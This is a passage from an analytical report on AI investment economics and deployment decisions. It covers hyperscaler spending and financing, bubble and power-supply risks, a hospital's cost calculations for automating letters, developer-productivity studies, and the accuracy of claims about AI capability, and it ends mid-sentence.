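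Until recently, the largest companies could pay for this investment with cash from their operations. In the first nine months of 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta took in $402 billion in operating cash and invested $257 billion. In the same months of 2026, they took in $498 billion and invested $497 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion of investment for the same period, which would slightly exceed their operating cash. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent over $66 billion a year earlier.

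The third quarter was worse than the nine-month period as a whole. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in, compared with a surplus of $36 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft still had a surplus of nearly $19 billion.

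Borrowing has filled the gap. The five companies in the table issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, in the first nine months of 2026. LaC News24 reports that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion in 2027. Some obligations do not yet appear as debt. By March 2026 Microsoft had signed leases worth $197 billion that had not started, mostly for data centres. Alphabet had promised more than $70 billion of support for infrastructure that other companies were building.

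Revenue is also growing fast. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, and Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year by the spring, up 123%. Whether this is enough depends on how much the equipment must earn. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a 15% return and that AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year, so each dollar of capital has to bring in about 40 cents a year after running costs. On those assumptions, Microsoft's planned spending for 2026 would need to earn $68 billion a year. Some of that spending is for ordinary cloud services, and at its recent growth rate the AI business would reach $82 billion in revenue by spring 2027. But part of this revenue goes on running costs, so even a one-year pause in growth would leave a large shortfall.

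Signed contracts protect cloud companies only to the extent that their customers can pay. By spring 2026, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business together had about $1.6 trillion of contracted future sales, not all of them for AI. Some of the largest customers are AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to forecast their own demand. If their revenue came a year late, they might be unable to pay for everything they had contracted to buy.

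### Inferring expectations from spending

Wachter and Wachter ask how productive the companies must think AI will be to justify the spending, rather than whether it will be that productive. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works for the investment firm Point72.

They start from the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022. If this only replaced worn-out equipment, at 25% a year, the companies owned $620 billion of AI capital. Now suppose a breakthrough multiplies the productivity of the AI sector by *J*. In the model, companies then want *J* times as much capital. They expand in the first year and spend the next three replacing a quarter of the larger stock each year, so their total spending over four years is

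620 × (1.75*J* − 0.75).

Spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which gives a *J* of about 2.7. If the jump were smaller, the companies would lose money on the investment.

Companies may also invest because another jump might come. They have to choose their capital before they know, and the model measures the effect of this possibility with

Ω(*p*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* × e^((1−α)ξ).

Here *p* is the probability of another jump in the following year, ξ is the natural logarithm of *J*, or 0.99, and α is capital's share in production, which Wachter and Wachter set at one third. If there is no chance of a jump, Ω is 1. If the chance is 50%, the calculation is

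Ω = 0.5 + 0.5 × e^(0.66) = 1.47.

Desired capital grows with Ω raised to the power 1/(1 − α), here 1.5, so it rises by 78% if companies can adjust at once. The result does not depend much on α. With a capital share of 0.4, the rise would be 76%.

This extra capital is a rational bet that can still go wrong. In the model, a 50% chance of a jump raises desired capital from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. If no jump comes and the chance falls back to 4%, companies want only $1,763 billion and own two-thirds more than that. At 25% depreciation, the surplus would disappear in a little under two years if they bought nothing. A rich cloud company could bear that pause in buying, but it would be very hard on the firms that sell it chips.

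Wachter and Wachter allow for two possible further jumps, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI share of output | Added GDP | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter put added growth at up to 58 percentage points by 2030 in their abstract, but at about 40 in their introduction. They do not explain the difference, but it probably reflects the time it takes to build capacity. The 58% applies once companies have all the capital they want, almost $13 trillion. In a slower version of the model, companies close a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want each year. At that rate, they would own between $4.1 trillion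 and $4.6 trillion by 2030, and AI would have added 39% to 41% to GDP. The remaining growth would come after 2030.

The last column may matter more to a supplier than the growth figures. In the moderate scenario, the first jump was real and the companies were right to invest, yet their spending settles 60% below the 2027 estimate. A chip factory or turbine maker that expands to meet 2027 orders could therefore fail even if AI succeeds.

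### Other explanations for the spending

Only the size of the first jump comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances because they represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the 25% probability of the singularity scenario is an assumption. The figure of 2.7 also depends heavily on spending that has not happened yet. If the companies only repeated their 2026 spending in 2027, *J* would be 2.4, based on the June figures.

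Part of the spending may be a bet on later breakthroughs. The model assumes that companies ignored this possibility before 2028. If they instead saw a 50% chance of another jump while investing, a first jump of about 1.9 would explain the same amount of capital.

Cheap finance could explain some of it, but not most. In the model, lowering the required return from 15% to 10% raises desired capital by 22% without any gain in productivity, so a jump of 2.2 would be enough. Finance could explain all of it only if investors accepted a return of about minus 4% a year. Its effect is limited because depreciation, which low interest rates do not slow, makes up most of the cost of owning chips.

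Rivalry is a stronger alternative explanation. Wachter and Wachter cite Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed in 1980 that companies competing for a prize that mostly goes to the winner will together invest too much. If five companies each build for 40% of a market, together they build twice the capacity it needs. Wachter and Wachter also repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required jump ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so each company's spending still implies a large gain, although the calculation does not show that all five can be right.

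The companies may also be wrong. Their spending shows what managers believe or what they fear missing. Wachter and Wachter say that if the productivity gain does not appear, the buildout will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

A 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu suggests the same. He calculated from the tasks AI could perform that it would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.7% over ten years. In an economy the size of the United States, that is worth about $220 billion a year by the end of those ten years, less than a third of what the five companies planned in June to spend in 2026 alone. The comparison is rough, because the companies sell worldwide and new equipment adds output of its own. Acemoglu's estimate also predates agents that can complete hours of work. Even so, his estimate and the investors'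 expectations are unlikely to both be right.

Epoch AI's GATE model, from 2025, is at the other extreme. It assumes that more compute lets AI automate a growing share of all work, and calculates how much investment would be worthwhile. With its standard settings, that amount is many times what companies spend, because human labour is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that enough compute can automate nearly everything. GATE is therefore useful for estimating how much an investor who expects full automation should spend, but not for judging whether to expect it.

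### Whether it is a bubble

The price of an asset can be written as *P* = *F* + *B*, where *F* is the value of the income it will probably earn and *B*, the bubble, is whatever buyers pay on top because they hope to sell for more. Bubbles are hard to identify because nobody can observe *F*, which for AI depends on disputed forecasts of capability and demand.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with localised bubbles. As of May 2026, they saw signs of a bubble in privately held model developers with very high valuations, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They considered the largest infrastructure companies better supported because of their revenue and profits.

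Dividing the industry like this is sensible, but the parts are not independent. Wang and Chen cite record sales at the chip maker Nvidia, $81.6 billion in a single quarter, as evidence against a pure bubble. Most of that money is capital spending by the companies whose investments are in question, so it doesn't show that their customers will pay. Wang and Chen also name borrowing as a warning sign, and the largest companies have used up their surplus cash since the paper was written.

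Central banks worry mainly about how a fall in asset prices would affect lenders and households. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that valuations looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. Borrowing has grown since then, so a correction could cause larger losses for lenders.

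People often compare the AI buildout with the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Several went bankrupt, including WorldCom in 2002. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP, according to Wachter and Wachter. The five companies' spending was equivalent to 1.2% of US GDP in 2025 and, on the June forecast, 2.4% in 2026, although these figures include spending outside the US.

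The telecoms investors' purchase was safer in one way, because fibre lasts for decades. Cable that was useless in 2001 could carry video ten years later, usually for a new owner who had bought it cheaply. AI chips that stand idle for four years are worth little. But a glut of chips would end sooner, and today's biggest spenders have large profits from other businesses, which most of the failed telecoms companies lacked.

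Wachter and Wachter prefer the comparison with US railways. Track grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916 and has since shrunk to about 93,000. GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, which shows that a country can gain from a network that later proves too large. These figures don't show whether the people who paid for the railways earned a good return, which is what an investor or a pension fund needs to know.

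### Electricity and public investment

Power takes longer to supply than almost anything else in a data centre. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts the wait for new gas turbines at five to seven years. In Texas, the grid operator forecast in 2025 that data centres, including those that mine cryptocurrency, would need another 33 gigawatts by 2031, while developers have announced plans for about 100. A planner who builds enough power supply for every announced project may build about three times what is needed.

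Converting money into power is another source of confusion. Wachter and Wachter convert the capital in their moderate scenario into 141 gigawatts, using a cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt based on Amodei's remarks, but Amodei was referring to an annual cost. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion to build and equip a gigawatt, the same capital corresponds to only about 43 gigawatts.

Building more supply may be unprofitable even when demand is certain to grow. Crosier and colleagues model an owner of power plants who sells at the market price. Each new plant adds sales but lowers the price of all the electricity the owner already sells, an effect they call cannibalization. Expansion raises revenue only if the price falls by a smaller percentage than capacity grows.

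Suppose an owner has 60 gigawatts of capacity and the price is $50 per megawatt-hour, so revenue is $3 million an hour. Adding one gigawatt increases capacity by 1.7% but lowers the price by 2%, so revenue falls to $2.99 million. If demand then grows enough to raise the price to $55 without the new plant, the owner earns $3.3 million an hour without building and $3.29 million after building, because the plant still lowers the price by 2%. The new plant therefore reduces the owner's revenue even after demand grows, before counting the cost of building it.

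In simulations of Texas, demand from data centres grows by an average of 6 gigawatts a year while the owner's investment declines and can stop. If nobody built anything, prices would double in ten years. The result calls for caution because one owner controls all the supply in the model. A newcomer would earn the full price on an extra gigawatt and have no other plants whose revenue would fall. The model also stops counting revenue after six years, although real power plants last for decades, so investment would fall towards the end even if new plants did not reduce the owner's revenue from existing ones.

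Evidence from a real market supports the same conclusion, though the shortage there has several possible causes. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, raised its forecast of demand for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts. Its auction in July 2026 attracted only about 0.5 gigawatts of new supply for that period. Households share the cost of the shortage. PJM's independent monitor attributed 40% of the cost of the previous auction to data centres that had not yet opened.

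A government has a reason to invest in power supply that a private owner lacks. Adding supply lowers the price of electricity, which the owner counts as a loss but which for the public is mostly a transfer to customers, so a public investor should keep building after a private one stops. Power lines are also the least risky part of an AI buildout, since homes, factories and electric cars can use them if the data centres never open. The risk is larger for a line that serves only one remote site. A grid operator can reduce that risk by asking the developer for a deposit, or for a minimum payment over ten years whether or not the developer uses the power. This would also give developers a reason to withdraw speculative plans.

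State-owned compute is a riskier purchase because most of the money goes on equipment that ages quickly. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", large computing centres financed partly by public money. If a government buys €1 billion of chips one year before its researchers are ready to use them, it loses about €250 million. Buying a quarter of the chips each year would cost no more at constant prices and would keep part of the system up to date. The case for public compute is strongest when the need does not depend on how fast AI advances. For example, a laboratory that tests models for a regulator needs some capacity in every scenario. A state that hopes to rent out its chips at a profit has the same forecasting problem as Amodei and usually less information.

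### Hedges

The company in the earlier example could have ordered in stages. Suppose it signs fixed contracts for half of the compute and pays a fee of 10% to reserve the other half, which it can take or refuse at the start of each year. If revenue comes on time, it takes everything and makes 112 instead of 140. If revenue is a year late, it refuses the second half and makes 42 instead of losing 210. The reservation costs 28 in the good case and saves 252 in the bad one, so by the threshold formula it is worthwhile if the chance of a delay is above

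28 / (28 + 252) = 10%.

The supplier has to make the same calculation, because a delay would leave it with unused capacity that cost 280. A fee of 28 covers the expected loss only if the chance of a delay is below 10% or the supplier can find another customer. A buyer who is more worried about a delay than the supplier is should accept the offer, and a low fee from a well-informed supplier is mildly reassuring about demand.

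Investing in stages works best when the stages follow how long each part lasts. A developer can secure the land, the grid connection and the building first, for about a third of the total cost, and order the chips when customers have signed, though chip makers may have sold out by then.

Leasing data centres gives a company flexibility only if the leases are short. A two-year lease lets the company leave if demand is lower than expected, but a 15-year lease is as much of a fixed commitment as a loan. Alphabet's data-centre leases that had not started by March 2026 run for between one and 25 years, so the total value of a company's leases is little guide to how flexible the company is.

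Resale can also limit a loss. If the company in the example could rent out its spare capacity for 60% of what it paid, its three-year loss would shrink from 210 to 42. This works when one company has misjudged its own sales. If AI demand as a whole is late, every company will have spare chips at the same time and the price of capacity will drop. If the company recovered only 20% of what it paid, its loss would still be 154. A lender should therefore value chips as security at what they would sell for in a slump.

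Reusable sites hold their value better in an industry-wide slump because buyers can come from other industries. A site near a city, with ordinary cooling and a strong grid connection, could serve normal cloud computing or a factory. A remote site designed around a single developer's chips has few other uses. The more general design protects against a slump, but it may cost more or run AI less efficiently.

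Many of the arrangements companies now use move risk to others in the same industry without reducing the total. Oracle has customers pay in advance or bring their own chips. Suppliers, mainly Nvidia, let the data-centre company CoreWeave pay later for equipment, and this form of credit grew more than twelvefold in 2025. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. If demand came a year late, a chip maker could lose sales and have to cover its customers' debts in the same quarter. To measure the total exposure, bank supervisors would have to add up these guarantees across companies, because each one looks like a hedge in the accounts of the company that receives it.

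## Deploying today's models when better ones may follow

A hospital that rents an AI model by the month risks much less than the owner of a data centre. It can try the model on one kind of task and drop it if the results are poor. It still has to decide which tasks to hand over now and which to leave until models improve.

### When automating a task pays

Let *m* be the cost of running the model on one task, *k* the cost of checking its work, *e* the share of tasks in which an error gets past the check, and *d* the average damage from such an error. If *P* is the present cost of the task, including the errors that staff make, automating it pays when

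*m* + *k* + *e* × *d* < *P*.

Suppose medical secretaries spend 12 minutes on each clinic letter, at 50p a minute, and 0.5% of their letters contain an error that costs £150 to put right. The present cost is £6 + £0.75, or £6.75 a letter. A model drafts the letter for 20p but makes an error in 5% of letters. A secretary checks each draft in four minutes and catches four errors out of five, so 1% get through. The new cost is

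£0.20 + £2 + 0.01 × £150 = £3.70.

The hospital saves £3.05 a letter only because someone checks each draft. Without the check, a letter would cost £7.70. If a letter concerns a drug dose and an error costs £1,500, a checked draft costs £17.20 and a letter written by the secretary costs £13.50, so staff should keep writing those letters themselves.

The saving also depends on how carefully the secretaries check the letters. If their attention slips and they catch only two in five errors, the cost rises to £6.70 and the saving almost disappears. The hospital would not notice this unless it audited letters after sending them. If the model's own error rate fell below about 1.7%, the routine check would cost more than the errors it prevented.

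### Errors over many steps

Many jobs people want to give AI agents have dozens of steps, such as arranging a patient's tests, transport and follow-up. Because uncorrected errors accumulate, an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes a 50-step job only about 60% of the time. An organisation that needs 95% of its jobs to succeed can let this agent take about five steps between checks, or 51 if the agent is right 99.9% of the time at each step.

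Checking more often also reduces repeated work. If a perfect check comes only at the end and the agent starts again after a failure, a 50-step job takes 83 steps on average. With a check after every ten steps, it takes 55. A person's time may cost more than the 28 steps saved, so frequent checking works best where software can do it, for example by confirming that a booking exists in the calendar. Steps that nobody can undo, such as giving a drug, need a check beforehand in any case.

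This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. An agent that fails a task often fails it every time, so a second attempt by the same model may not help, and a person then has to take over.

### Whether to start now or wait

Astronomers faced a similar choice when the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months. In a light-hearted paper from 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when a researcher should put off buying a computer. If a job would take *L* months on today's machine, speed doubles every *D* months and the researcher waits *s* months before buying, the job finishes after

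*T* = *s* + *L* × 2^(−*s*/*D*).

Waiting one month adds a month to the first term. At the start, it also shortens the second term by about *L* × ln 2/*D* months. Waiting therefore helps only if

*L* > *D*/ln 2 ≈ 1.44*D*.

With *D* at 18 months, the limit is 26 months. For longer jobs, the best wait is

*s*\* = (*D*/ln 2) × ln(*L* × ln 2/*D*).

Under a rule for timing long computations, someone with a 41-month job should wait a year for faster processors and will then finish about three months sooner than by starting at once. *Computational Asteroseismology* cites the rule in its plans for a successor to the parallel computer specially built for its study of stars. Processor speeds had quadrupled soon after that first computer was finished.

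Suppose an archive has a job that would take today's AI system 12 months, and AI systems double their speed at this work every four months. The limit is 5.8 months, so under the formula the archive should wait 4.2 months before starting, and it finishes after ten. If progress stops on the day the archive decides to wait, it finishes after 16.2 months instead of 12. Waiting either saves two months or loses 4.2, so it saves time on average only if the chance of continued progress is above about 68%.

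The doubling time here must measure speed on the archive's own job. A doubling of the 50% time horizon means that a model can manage longer tasks, not that it does the same task twice as fast. The time people spend checking doesn't shrink as models improve, so only the model's share of the work counts towards *L*. If people do seven of the 12 months' work, the archive should start now.

More importantly, Gottbrath and colleagues assume that the researcher buys one machine and keeps it. The archive can rent a model and switch when a faster one appears. If switching were free and improvement steady, it would finish after

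*D* × log₂(1 + *L* × ln 2/*D*),

or about six and a half months, sooner than with any amount of waiting. The case for delay is therefore strongest for spending that ties the buyer to one model, such as a custom system that would need rebuilding for the next.

The formula leaves out the benefits lost by waiting, which come to £30,500 a month for a hospital that sends 10,000 clinic letters a month. It also leaves out what staff learn by using the tool, which may be why software developers' gains tend to grow with use. Progress may also stop. *Simulations* (2012), which makes the same argument for waiting, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail.

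### Who checks the extra work

Software companies offer some of the best evidence on checking because they record who wrote and who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged.

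Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two other methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, either of which could be due to chance, though they think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Their month-by-month estimates put output at 1.5 times its pre-AI level after three months of use and at twice its pre-AI level after nine. Heavy users may have been the people with more to do, so some of this growth may not come from learning.

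The company paid for AI tools without limits, which makes it an unusually favourable case. Even there, the gain was only 12% in code collections started before 2022, and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones. A hospital with a 20-year-old records system should probably plan on a gain closer to 12%.

Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure misses faults that nobody has found yet.

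AI reviewers have not removed the burden of review elsewhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews suggesting that teams adopt AI review because they have too much to review, but its results do not support the idea that AI review solves the problem. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. A buyer applying the automation rule should therefore measure *k* during a trial and expect it to change as volume grows.

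### From more code to more products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Among those who had adopted every type of AI tool, commits, the small sets of changes developers save as they work, rose by 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

MIT Sloan explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which cannot release software directly. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140%. That is the fairer figure to compare with the 30% for releases, and the gap is still very large.

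Demirer and colleagues attribute it to human work that AI has not replaced, such as reviewing changes and launching products. Their estimates imply that AI output and human effort substitute for each other poorly. If the two count equally and both start at 1, output at one stage of production is

*Y* = (½ × *A*^(−3) + ½ × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3),

where *A* is what the AI supplies and *H* the human effort. (The equal weights are only an illustration.) Doubling *A* raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of *A* would raise it by only 26%. An organisation in this position would gain more from hiring reviewers or simplifying approvals than from buying a better model, unless the better model could also do some of the reviewing.

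More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The study could not measure quality directly and did not cover software that companies build for themselves.

A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton used records from more than 700 companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After companies introduced coding agents, the volume of code rose by 30%, but the rate at which they completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly. The average time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%.

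### METR's trials of developer speed

To test whether AI helps developers finish tasks faster, METR asked 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks allowed AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. AI increased their time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. A hospital that asks its secretaries whether a tool saves time could get an equally wrong answer.

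METR (2026) published results in February from a second experiment with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason, so the experiment probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to keep people.

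The 19% slowdown therefore no longer describes current tools, but no equally good measurement has replaced it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, and their median estimates were a threefold gain in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

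Time savings can overstate AI's value because people use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but the dashboard may not be worth even one hour. For a hospital, the number of correct letters sent per week is a better measure of value than the time saved on each letter.

### Results for whole organisations

A survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June found a similar gap between individual and company results (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Among organisations with yearly revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents beyond pilots rose from 27% to 40% in a year,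 while among smaller ones it stayed at 22%.

Part of the explanation may be that a secretary who saves eight minutes on a letter improves the hospital's finances only if the hospital uses those minutes for something else or pays for less of the secretary's time. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations with the largest gains had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. That fits the explanation, but the group with the largest gains had only 92 respondents, and successful companies may find it easier to reorganise.

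The survey also gives a reason not to cut staff in advance. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026, 14% said it had.

### Prices and contracts

The cost of a fixed level of capability tends to fall because developers need less compute to reach it each year. By the slowest of the estimates cited earlier, they need about a third as much as the year before. If prices fall at the same rate, a buyer who renews each year for three years pays 1 + 1/3 + 1/9, or about 1.44 times today's annual price, while one who signs for three years at today's price pays 3 times that price. The three-year contract would need a discount of more than half to cost less.

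Bills can rise even when the price of a token, the small unit of text that suppliers charge for, falls. A survey by Tinkoff and colleagues finds that about one in five organisations has limited its use of AI because of running costs. Michael Chui, who co-wrote it, says that token prices have fallen but customers' use has grown even faster. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding tool went from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Prices may also rise, as most respondents in a survey by The Pragmatic Engineer expect. A one-year contract with a spending cap and a right to renew at the same price protects the buyer whether prices rise or fall.

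The best model is worth its price mainly where errors are expensive. Suppose a leading model costs £2 a letter instead of 20p and makes half as many errors. The total cost of a routine letter then rises from £3.70 to £4.75, so the hospital should keep using the cheap model for those. The total cost of a letter about drug doses falls from £17.20 to £11.50, which is also less than the £13.50 it costs when a secretary writes it, so the hospital should use the better model there.

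### Planning for either future

A deployment is safest if it pays for itself with today's model before the first contract ends. If the letter system costs £60,000 to set up, it recovers that cost in two months, and any later improvement is a bonus. A project that makes sense only with next year's model depends on a forecast. The hospital can prepare for such a project cheaply by tidying its records and collecting test cases, and delay the decision to go ahead until it knows more.

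Suppliers withdraw models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, so the hospital should keep its instructions, records and checks in its own systems, where another model can use them. It doesn't need to change models at every release. If a new model costs £20,000 to test and adjust and saves 30p a letter, the change takes almost seven months to pay for itself, by which time a better model may be available.

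Each new model needs to be tested on the organisation's own work, because a published benchmark score or time horizon is weak evidence of how well it will handle clinic letters. The hospital could keep several hundred past letters with known correct versions, including cases that earlier models got wrong, and test every new release on the same set. It would need about 180 letters in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.7%, the point at which routine checks stop being worthwhile. A model with a true error rate of 1% would pass that test only one time in six, so a larger test that allows a few errors is fairer.

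The hospital can then use test results to decide how much authority to give the model. At first the model only drafts letters, and a secretary approves each one. After enough good results, it might send routine appointment letters by itself while staff check a random sample. Letters about drug doses would stay at the first stage for longer, and the law may require human oversight for some medical uses however well the model performs. When the supplier changes the model, the hospital should go back to checking every letter until the new version has passed the tests. If progress stalls, the model stays at the stage its test results support.

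Staff also need to be able to take the work back. Writing 5% of the letters without the model would cost the hospital about £1,500 a month in lost savings, but it would keep the secretaries in practice and show how the model's error rate compares with theirs. The hospital would still be short of staff if the model were withdrawn. It needed about 13 full-time secretaries to produce 10,000 letters a month before automation, and it needs about five with the model. Those five could write only 3,750 letters a month without it, so the hospital has to decide in advance which letters would come first and where it would find temporary help.

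## Stating present limits and future possibilities accurately

A hospital can test a model on its own clinic letters, but for most other decisions it has to rely on what developers, researchers and journalists report about AI. These reports can overclaim, by saying a system can do more than the evidence shows, or underclaim, by saying it can do less.

### How researchers came to understate AI

Underclaims about AI get less attention than overclaims. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that researchers in language technology had tried so hard to resist hype that they were making false or misleading statements about what the best systems could not do.

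His clearest example concerns SQuAD, a test in which a model answers questions about a passage of text. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting text to the passages and found that it fooled leading systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original questions and 39 on one of the altered sets. Two years later the model XLNet scored 89 and 69, which reduced the drop from 42 points to 20. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

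Some of this delay occurs because careful analysis takes time. Bowman took a random sample of ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and half examined only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The choice of model could reverse a conclusion. BERT did slightly worse than chance on a test of common-sense reasoning, while DeBERTa, a newer model with a similar design, scored 96%. Anyone who surveyed this literature would have compared the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones. A three-year lag is an even bigger problem now, because the length of task that AI agents can complete would grow about 500-fold in that time if it doubled every four months.

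Adversarial tests can also mislead. To build one, people write questions and keep those that a chosen model gets wrong. That model scores zero on the finished test whether it fails 40% of ordinary questions or 1%, and similar models also tend to do badly. Even a careful person could score zero on a test made up of questions on which they disagree with the majority. Adversarial tests are good for finding weaknesses, but they are a poor measure of general ability. Bowman found a paper that used results from such tests to claim that language models ignore negation.

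Bowman also discusses Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 philosophical argument that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it. But the argument is not evidence of how well a model will translate or answer questions, and it does not apply to models that also learn from images. Other researchers cited it as if it were a finding about performance. One paper used it to justify a new training technique that still relied on form alone, and so could not have solved the problem Bender and Koller described.

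Bowman thinks underclaiming, or understating what AI can do, leads researchers to waste effort on problems that are already solved and to lose credibility with funders and journalists. It also makes present harms harder to prevent. For example, a company that screens job applicants with a model can see that it saves time. If researchers insist that the model understands nothing, the company may also ignore their accurate warning that it is biased. And if experts deny progress that has already happened, governments will be less prepared for later advances, which Bowman thinks could be catastrophic.

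His evidence that researchers misreported results is good, because anyone can check the papers. His evidence that this did damage is weaker, because he gives no case of a company that stopped listening to researchers for this reason. Forecasters later underestimated AI progress, but nobody has shown that papers like these were a cause.

Resisting hype may not be the main motive for underclaiming. One commenter on a draft of the paper pointed out that academics in many fields underclaim because a new method looks better if the existing ones look bad, a paper seems more important if its problem is still unsolved, and researchers copy citations without checking them. In 2021, for example, the developers of Delphi, a model that makes ethical judgements, reported that it scored 91% while GPT-3 scored 52%, but GPT-3 scored about 84% when it was first shown a few examples. Bowman agreed that his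 explanation was a little too charitable. He had chosen it partly to avoid losing the trust of the researchers he was criticising.

The remedy for weak comparisons depends on why researchers make them. Researchers who benefit from a weak comparison will not change because someone asks them to worry less about hype, so a journal could require them to compare their method with the best available model, set up the way people normally use it.

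### The case against taking developers at their word

Critics of AI hype see the larger problem in company announcements. The forum post *Against credulous ai hype* recommends reading model releases and their documentation as advertising, because billions of dollars of investment can depend on them. The computer scientist Cal Newport is also suspicious of AI companies' warnings. The blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* quotes an op-ed in which he accuses the companies of "doom-trolling" and tells consumers to ask what benefit they get for their money.

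A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. OpenAI had an obvious interest in announcing that GPT-6 Astra had almost perfectly solved ARC-AGI-3. The model's score with the benchmark's standard harness was much lower, but still far above anything a model had achieved six months earlier. The headline would have led readers to overestimate the model, but they would have missed a large improvement if they had dismissed it as advertising.

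### The parts of a sound statement

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He applies this rule only to failures because successes usually carry over to the next generation of models. That exemption seems too generous. A success may depend on special software or on test questions that the developer used in training, so reports of success need the same details.

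For planning, a statement about capability should include a few more parts.

| Part | What people often leave out |
|---|---|
| System and version | Which model, and what software surrounds it, when the statement says only "AI" |
| Date | When someone ran the test, which may be long before publication |
| Task | The kind of task and its length |
| Success rate | How often the system succeeds, and how uncertain that figure is |
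| Test conditions | Whether the system had tools or several attempts, and whether testers chose questions to defeat it |
| Kind of limit | Whether someone measured the failure or argues that it is permanent |
| What would overturn it | The result that would make the statement wrong or out of date |

Take the overclaim "Claude Opus 4.6 can do 12 hours of an engineer's work by itself". A sound version would be:

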